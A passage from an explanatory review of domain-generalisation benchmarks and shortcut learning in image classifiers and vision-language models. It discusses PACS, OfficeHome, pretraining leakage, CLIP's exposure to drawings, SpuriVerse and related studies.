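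An inverse line may therefore come from noisy labels as well as from a changing shortcut, which is a concern for medical data. A model can also rely on a shortcut when the line is rising, which seems a more serious problem for the misspecification argument. The version with clean labels has a rising line, but ERM still relied heavily on colour there when it had few training images. Discarding every dataset with a rising line would therefore discard some tests that can expose a shortcut when training data are limited.

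### Whether new styles are worth testing

One reply to the misspecification argument is that a correlation isn't spurious if it still holds on average in new data. On this view, a network is right to rely on texture if texture helps in most of the domains where people use the network. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues answer that a model can do well on average and still serve a particular group of people badly. For example, if gender and occupation are correlated in both the training and test data, a system that relies on that correlation will score well but fail the people who don't fit it.

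Another reply is that recognising objects in new styles is useful in itself. Someone who wants to search a museum's drawings with a classifier trained on photographs needs accuracy on drawings, whether or not the old cues reverse. The misspecification argument limits what a researcher can conclude from a PACS score, but it doesn't show that PACS is a bad test of this ability. A method that gains two points on PACS is better at recognising objects in new styles, but the gain could come from generally better features rather than from ignoring a shortcut.

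Missing cues are a borderline case. The condition in the 2024 paper includes correlations that weaken, and texture can't predict the label in a sketch with no surface texture. PACS could therefore expose a network that relied on texture alone. But networks that learn texture well usually seem to learn shape well too, which would explain the strong rising line for sketches. The restyling experiments on PACS are better evidence about texture than the line, because they changed how useful texture was in training and measured the effect.

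*OoD-Bench* recommends testing every method on both kinds of dataset. That seems safest, since a good score on one kind is weak evidence that a method will do well on the other.

### Datasets proposed as better tests

Some newer datasets are designed to combine the clear reversal of Colored MNIST, which is very simple, with the realistic pictures of PACS, which has no known reversal. In 2023, Lynch and colleagues released Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of dog breeds. Each breed appears with particular backgrounds in training, and the pairings change at test time. An image generator lets the makers control these pairings almost as exactly as the colours in Colored MNIST, while the network still has to recognise an animal in a realistic scene. Spawrious also includes tasks with several shortcuts at once.

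*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) argues that synthetic datasets like this cover few tasks and few spurious correlations, all of which their makers know in advance. It introduces a broader test for vision-language models, on which the best model scored 37.9%. That result is more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

Datasets such as PACS and OfficeHome have few domains, which gives researchers few ways to vary the training and test conditions. *NICO++* (2023), a successor to NICO, provides many more labelled domains that all the classes share. It also measures a dataset's covariate shift, a change in what the pictures look like, and its concept shift, a change in which label goes with a given picture. The paper argues that a good benchmark has a large covariate shift and little concept shift, so that the task is difficult but solvable.

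This standard is hard to reconcile with the one Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues propose. The original Colored MNIST passes their standard but fails the one in *NICO++*, because the most likely label for a green 7 changes between training and test. The version with clean labels has no concept shift, so it passes the *NICO++* standard, but it fails theirs because its line slopes upward. If the same picture always has the same label, a classifier that learned the training task perfectly would also be right on the test pictures, as long as the training data covered everything in them. Such a dataset can show whether a network learns the stable feature from limited data, but not whether it would avoid a shortcut that predicts the training labels better than the stable feature does.

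## Pretrained models and test styles they have already seen

Nearly every network in the PACS and OfficeHome experiments was pretrained on other images, usually ImageNet or a much larger collection of captioned images from the web. The network may therefore have already been trained on images in the style of the held-out domain, and it certainly has if that domain is photographs. Colored MNIST largely avoids this problem because networks are usually trained on it from random weights.

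### Testing for leakage from ImageNet

Yu and colleagues looked for such leakage by training a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights in two ways. They either froze the network and trained only a new final layer on the training domains, or trained the whole network with ERM. The frozen network depends more on ImageNet, so it should do worse than the fully trained one if accuracy on the held-out domain comes mainly from the training domains.

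| Held-out domain | Final layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| PACS photo | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS art painting | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS cartoon | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS sketch | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| OfficeHome real-world | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| OfficeHome product | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| OfficeHome art | 64.0% | 61.1% |
| OfficeHome clip art | 50.3% | 51.1% |

The frozen network did better on three of the four OfficeHome domains and slightly better on the PACS photographs. It averaged 67.9% on OfficeHome, against 65.5% from training the whole network. That 2.4-point gain is larger than CORAL's lead over ERM on OfficeHome in DomainBed.

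Freezing worked less well on domains further from ImageNet. Yu and colleagues measured that distance with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of a network's features in two sets of pictures and is zero if both match. The three OfficeHome domains where freezing helped had distances between 57 and 78. Clip art, where it made little difference, was at 92. The drawn and painted domains of PACS, where it did serious harm, were between 128 and 210.

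Besides leakage, feature distortion could explain this result. Yu and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that training a whole network can distort features that were already good, so a frozen network could be more accurate wherever ImageNet features suit the test domain. Either way, much of the accuracy on OfficeHome comes from ImageNet rather than the training domains. On the PACS sketches, by contrast, training the whole network on photographs, paintings and cartoons raised accuracy by 31 points, so the network must have learned a lot from those domains.

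### Rankings without ImageNet labels

Yu and colleagues recommend starting from random weights or from self-supervised pretraining, which uses unlabeled images. With self-supervised MoCo-v2 weights, training the whole ResNet-50 on OfficeHome gave 57.3% accuracy, and training only the final layer gave 43.4%. Training only the final layer no longer gives higher accuracy, which they take as a sign of less leakage.

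The change may only mean that self-supervised features work badly without further training. Frozen features from SimCLR, another self-supervised method, scored only 11.8% on OfficeHome, so full training would have scored higher with or without leakage. The drop in accuracy when the whole network is trained is more informative. Without ImageNet's labels, this accuracy fell from 65.5% to 57.3% on OfficeHome, but only from 85.3% to 84.1% on PACS. The labels may matter more on OfficeHome because it has more classes and they are harder to tell apart.

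The team then compared ten methods again. The table shows each method's average accuracy over PACS, OfficeHome and three other datasets, with its rank in brackets.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | ResNet-50, no labels | Transformer, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9% (1) | 69.0% (1) | 73.8% (1) |
| CORAL | 70.9% (2) | 67.8% (3) | 71.9% (3) |
| Fishr | 70.2% (3) | 65.4% (8) | 71.8% (6) |
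| SagNet | 70.2% (4) | 65.2% (9) | 71.2% (9) |
| ERM | 69.6% (6) | 65.7% (6) | 71.8% (5) |
| RSC | 69.0% (7) | 67.9% (2) | 72.0% (2) |
| IRM | 67.5% (9) | 65.5% (7) | 71.6% (7) |

SWAD, which averages weights during training, came first every time. Fishr fell from third to eighth with the unlabelled ResNet-50, but was only 0.3 points behind ERM. With the transformer, the methods ranked second to seventh were within 0.4 points of each other, so their order means little. RSC's rise is more convincing with the ResNet-50, where it went from 0.6 points behind ERM to 2.2 ahead.

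Besides changing the pretraining, the new comparison held out two domains at once on the two largest datasets and used a smaller hyperparameter search. Some of the older scores also came from other papers.

Only DomainNet and NICO++ are large enough for training from random weights. The ranking of methods trained that way had a correlation of 0.26 with the ranking under labelled pretraining, and of 0.58 and 0.60 with the rankings under the two kinds of unlabelled pretraining. These figures favour unlabelled pretraining as a substitute for training from scratch, but none of them reaches the roughly 0.65 that a rank correlation across ten methods needs to be statistically significant by the usual test.

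### CLIP on PACS and OfficeHome

CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text, and its training pulls the features of each picture towards those of its caption. It can therefore classify pictures without any training on the task, an approach known as zero-shot classification:

1. Write a sentence for every class, such as "a photo of a giraffe".
2. Use the two networks to turn the picture and each sentence into lists of features.
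3. Choose the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the picture.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

similarity = (picture · sentence) ÷ (‖picture‖ × ‖sentence‖)

Teterwak and colleagues tested a medium-sized CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned web images. The scores below are for training with one domain held out, except in the zero-shot and last rows.

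| Method | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no further training | 97.0% | 85.4% |
| ERM | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| SWAD | 92.4% | 81.8% |
| MIRO | 96.4% | 85.8% |
| CLIPood | 96.8% | 88.3% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 97.2% | 87.9% |
| Trained on all four domains | 97.2% | 86.2% |

ERM made the model worse by about 12 points on PACS and 10 on OfficeHome. MIRO and CLIPood are designed to prevent this. MIRO keeps the trained features close to CLIP's original ones, and CLIPood averages the original and trained weights and keeps using the text network. The best scores beat zero-shot classification by only 0.2 points on PACS and 2.9 on OfficeHome. A method can therefore beat ERM by a large margin on these datasets mostly because it does less damage to the pretrained model.

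### CLIP without drawings

CLIP's zero-shot scores could mean that training on varied photographs prepares a network for drawings, or that CLIP's training data already included many drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) distinguished between these explanations by training CLIP only on photographs.

Removing near-duplicates from LAION-400M left about 200 million pictures. Of these, 19,000 were labelled by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the picture kept its fine texture. A photograph with a mild filter counted as natural, for example, and a sketch or a flat graphic as a rendition. Classifiers trained on these labels then produced one set of 57 million natural pictures and another of 16 million renditions. They were set strictly, so that about 98% of the pictures assigned to a category belonged there.

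The 16 million renditions make up at least 7.9% of the collection, and a looser setting of the classifiers raised the estimate to 13.9%. The corresponding figures for ImageNet were 0.4% and 1.2%. PACS has fewer than 10,000 pictures in total, so the CLIP model that Teterwak and colleagues tested was probably trained on over a thousand times as many renditions as PACS contains.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained several CLIP models from scratch, each on a different set of 57 million pictures. They tested the models on photographs and renditions from ImageNet-style datasets and DomainNet, after removing test pictures that belonged to the wrong category.

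| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from training cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but hardly changed accuracy on photographs. Putting renditions back restored the accuracy, as the second and third rows show, so the natural set was not simply a worse collection. On most rendition tests, the natural-only models scored about 0.4 times as high as models trained on random web pictures. This held at every size from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so more photographs alone would probably not close the gap.

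These tests have hundreds of classes, so 17.8% is still far above guessing. Some of what a network learns from photographs carries over to drawings. In another experiment, models that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. The 17.8% may be slightly too high, though, because if 2% of the natural set was misclassified, it still contained over a million ambiguous pictures or renditions.

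The study didn't test PACS or OfficeHome, but DomainNet includes sketches, paintings and clip art, so similar results seem likely there.

### Pictures that CLIP already matches to their labels

Teterwak and colleagues tested two predictors of which held-out pictures a CLIP model classifies correctly after further training. The first was the picture's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M. The second was alignment, the cosine similarity between the picture and the sentence for its correct class, measured before any further training. Alignment strongly predicted accuracy, which rose from close to zero for the worst-aligned pictures to nearly perfect for the best-aligned, while nearest-neighbour similarity predicted it only weakly.

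The weak result for nearest neighbours is consistent with the natural-only experiment. A network may need many sketches in training to learn how sketches represent objects, without needing one that closely resembles the test picture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had earlier removed close matches to the test sets from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 11 million renditions remained in the data.

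Alignment has a built-in advantage as a predictor because zero-shot CLIP uses the same similarity to choose its answer. The new model in the main test was also trained to imitate CLIP's image and text features, which should preserve much of the original pattern.

To compare methods, Teterwak and colleagues divided the pictures at an alignment of 0.21, where accuracy began to rise noticeably. They left out pictures below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, which often contained the object's written name.

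| | PACS, well aligned | PACS, poorly aligned | OfficeHome, well aligned | OfficeHome, poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 98.5% | 81.4% | 88.9% | 48.1% |
| CLIPood | 97.7% | 87.2% | 90.9% | 63.9% |
| Trained on all four domains | 97.8% | 92.9% | 88.5% | 61.9% |

They conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining instead of learning new features that generalise. The OfficeHome results don't support this very well. CLIPood gained 15.8 points over zero-shot on the poorly aligned pictures and only 2.0 on the others. On the poorly aligned pictures, it also did slightly better than the model trained on all four domains, so its remaining errors there probably come from hard pictures and not from failure to generalise.

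The conclusion fits TerraIncognita, the camera-trap dataset, much better. On its poorly aligned pictures, CLIPood scored 19.9%, while the model trained on all the domains scored 83.2%. But CLIPood also trailed on the well-aligned pictures, with 63.5% against 93.4%, so good alignment doesn't guarantee good results.

### A remedy for users and a problem for benchmarks

Someone who needs a sketch classifier benefits from having sketches in the pretraining data, because they don't have to collect and label new ones. CLIP's zero-shot score of 97.0% on PACS is a good reason to use it for such a task, though the damage done by ERM is a reason to be careful about training it further. Yu and colleagues likewise recommend the strongest available weights when the aim is accuracy on the test domain.

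The same score is poor evidence that CLIP can handle a style it has never seen. It also makes PACS a poor way to compare training methods that start from CLIP, since a method can score well by changing the network as little as possible. Giving every method the same starting weights doesn't solve this, because some methods preserve those weights better than others.

The severity of the problem depends on the pretraining data and the test domain. ImageNet contains few renditions, so the PACS sketches are still a reasonable test for a network pretrained on it, although ImageNet includes many of the same objects. CLIP's pretraining data probably includes all four PACS styles. Photographs aren't a reasonable test for either network.

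Web pretraining also helps much less with pictures that are rare on the web. On TerraIncognita, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 33.2%, while the model trained on all the domains reached 92.4%. Someone installing cameras at a new site still has a domain generalisation problem, and a method that solved it would be useful even if it didn't improve accuracy on PACS.

### Whether larger models rely less on shortcuts

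A network can still use the background even when it has already seen the test style. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 recognition models and found that removing the natural background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. When only the background was left, six representative models still identified the correct object in 13.3% of pictures on average. These figures don't measure how often dependence on context causes mistakes.

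*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured the mistakes of 194 public CLIP-type models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, in zero-shot classification on ImageNet, the celebrity hair-colour task and UrbanCars. Each UrbanCars picture shows a city or country type of car, and the possible shortcuts are the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The table shows the rank correlation of accuracy with model size and with the amount of training data.

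| | ImageNet accuracy | Hair colour, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tend to come with more data and newer training methods, so the researchers also made 26 comparisons in which only model size changed. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy fell by 4.2 points on average, but it rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. In one family, three models of increasing size scored 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4%. Despite the lower average, model size seems to have no dependable effect on this test.

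Data quality may matter more. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the two groups of models also differ in design.

Worst-group accuracy can also be low for reasons other than shortcuts. A zero-shot model that predicts "truck" too often will do badly on city cars whatever the background. Changing the wording of the class sentences raised the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy from 0.05 to 0.19. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at separating real members of a class from misleading pictures. It used the AUC, which doesn't depend on a model's bias toward one answer, and this may explain part of the disagreement.

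Errors blamed on backgrounds can have other causes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) re-examined CLIP's errors on CounterAnimals, a test with animals in unusual surroundings, and traced many of them to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species.

### SpuriVerse

Vision-language models that answer questions don't have a fixed set of classes, so researchers can't simply list the groups and find the worst one. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* instead started from a model's mistakes and worked backwards:

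1. Collect the 11,225 questions that GPT-4o got wrong, out of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures.
2. Ask GPT-4o which mistakes a misleading cue could explain. This left 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.
3. For each question, generate ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same.
4. Keep the question if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

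This produced 124 shortcuts, each with one original picture and ten generated ones. In a typical case, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine and the model's answer is that it is raining. The fourth step is the most valuable because it tests the suspected cue directly instead of relying on someone's explanation of the mistake.

The table shows some of the 15 models tested. The ordinary questions come from the same sources as the original ones.

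| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Every model did worse than guessing on the original pictures. For GPT-4o, this is because the benchmark contains only questions it had failed. Other models probably make many of the same mistakes, so selecting these questions lowers their scores too. The scores show that these shortcuts mislead many models, but they don't measure how often the shortcuts occur in ordinary use. The 124 cases came from nearly 56,000 questions, although the strict filtering must have missed others.

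Warning the models about misleading cues raised GPT-4o's score from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original pictures and Qwen2.5-VL 7B's from 37.9% to 51.6%, with little change on ordinary questions.

The researchers also trained two models, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on some of the shortcuts and tested them on others. Each cell shows the two models' scores in that order.

| Extra training data | New shortcuts, original pictures | Ordinary questions |
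|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6%, 35.2% | 73.4%, 81.2% |
| Original pictures with shortcuts | 59.2%, 45.6% | 66.5%, 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with shortcuts | 80.0%, 78.4% | 56.8%, 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2%, 64.8% | 64.7%, 74.5% |

Training on generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on questions with shortcuts the models hadn't seen, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. The paper suggests that the models learned to ignore shortcuts in general, and that they normally rely on shortcuts for some of their accuracy.

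The position of the correct answers may explain part of this more simply. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, found that option B is correct in more than 60% of SpuriVerse questions. If the options stayed in their original order during training, a model could have improved on questions with new shortcuts just by learning to prefer B, which would also have lowered its scores on ordinary questions. A preference for B couldn't account for scores near 80% by itself, but the possibility makes both the gain and the loss hard to interpret.

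The models' scores before training were still low when Ye and colleagues shuffled the answer options, at 37.5% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 39.8% for Llama 3.2 11B and 33.6% for Gemma 3 12B. They then had a language model that couldn't see the picture ask Qwen short factual questions about it, such as how many people it showed. After training on 641 questions from other datasets, this system scored 53.8% on SpuriVerse. Qwen alone reached 47.4% when it reasoned step by step, so more than half of the improvement over 37.5% didn't require splitting the work between two models.

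### Newer vision-language models

*Causal-HalBench* (2025) reports that recent models such as Qwen2.5-VL can be markedly more susceptible to spurious correlations than older ones such as LLaVA-NeXT, despite doing better on general tests. It attributes this to larger training sets, which is hard to reconcile with the finding by Sarridis and colleagues that more training data was associated with better worst-group accuracy. The two studies tested different kinds of model, and neither varied the amount of data while keeping everything else the same.

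*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and six open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. Each test pair had a normal picture and one altered to contradict what is usually true, for example by changing the number of wings on a bird. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the normal pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. Many of the wrong answers described what is usual instead of what the picture showed.

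The test was deliberately hard because the questions mentioned the usual case before asking what was in the picture. The drop therefore reflects both what the models had learned and a misleading hint. Showing enlarged or cropped views of the altered part helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but several of the open models gained little or did worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

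*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tried to remove the shortcuts from three open models, LLaVA-1.6 7B, Qwen3-VL 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. In one version of the method, the researchers cut the object out of each picture to make two new ones, one with only the object and one with only the background. They then trained the model to keep answering "yes" to a question such as "Is there a dog?" for the first picture, and to make "yes" less likely for the second. The training loss has two parts:

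loss = loss on pictures to retain + λ × loss on pictures to forget

The weight λ sets how strongly the model should forget. The paper reports that the models named fewer objects that weren't in the image and made fewer errors from misleading backgrounds, while their general performance stayed about the same or improved in most tests. This version, like refitting a final layer on balanced data, requires someone to decide in advance which part of the image is the object and which is the shortcut.
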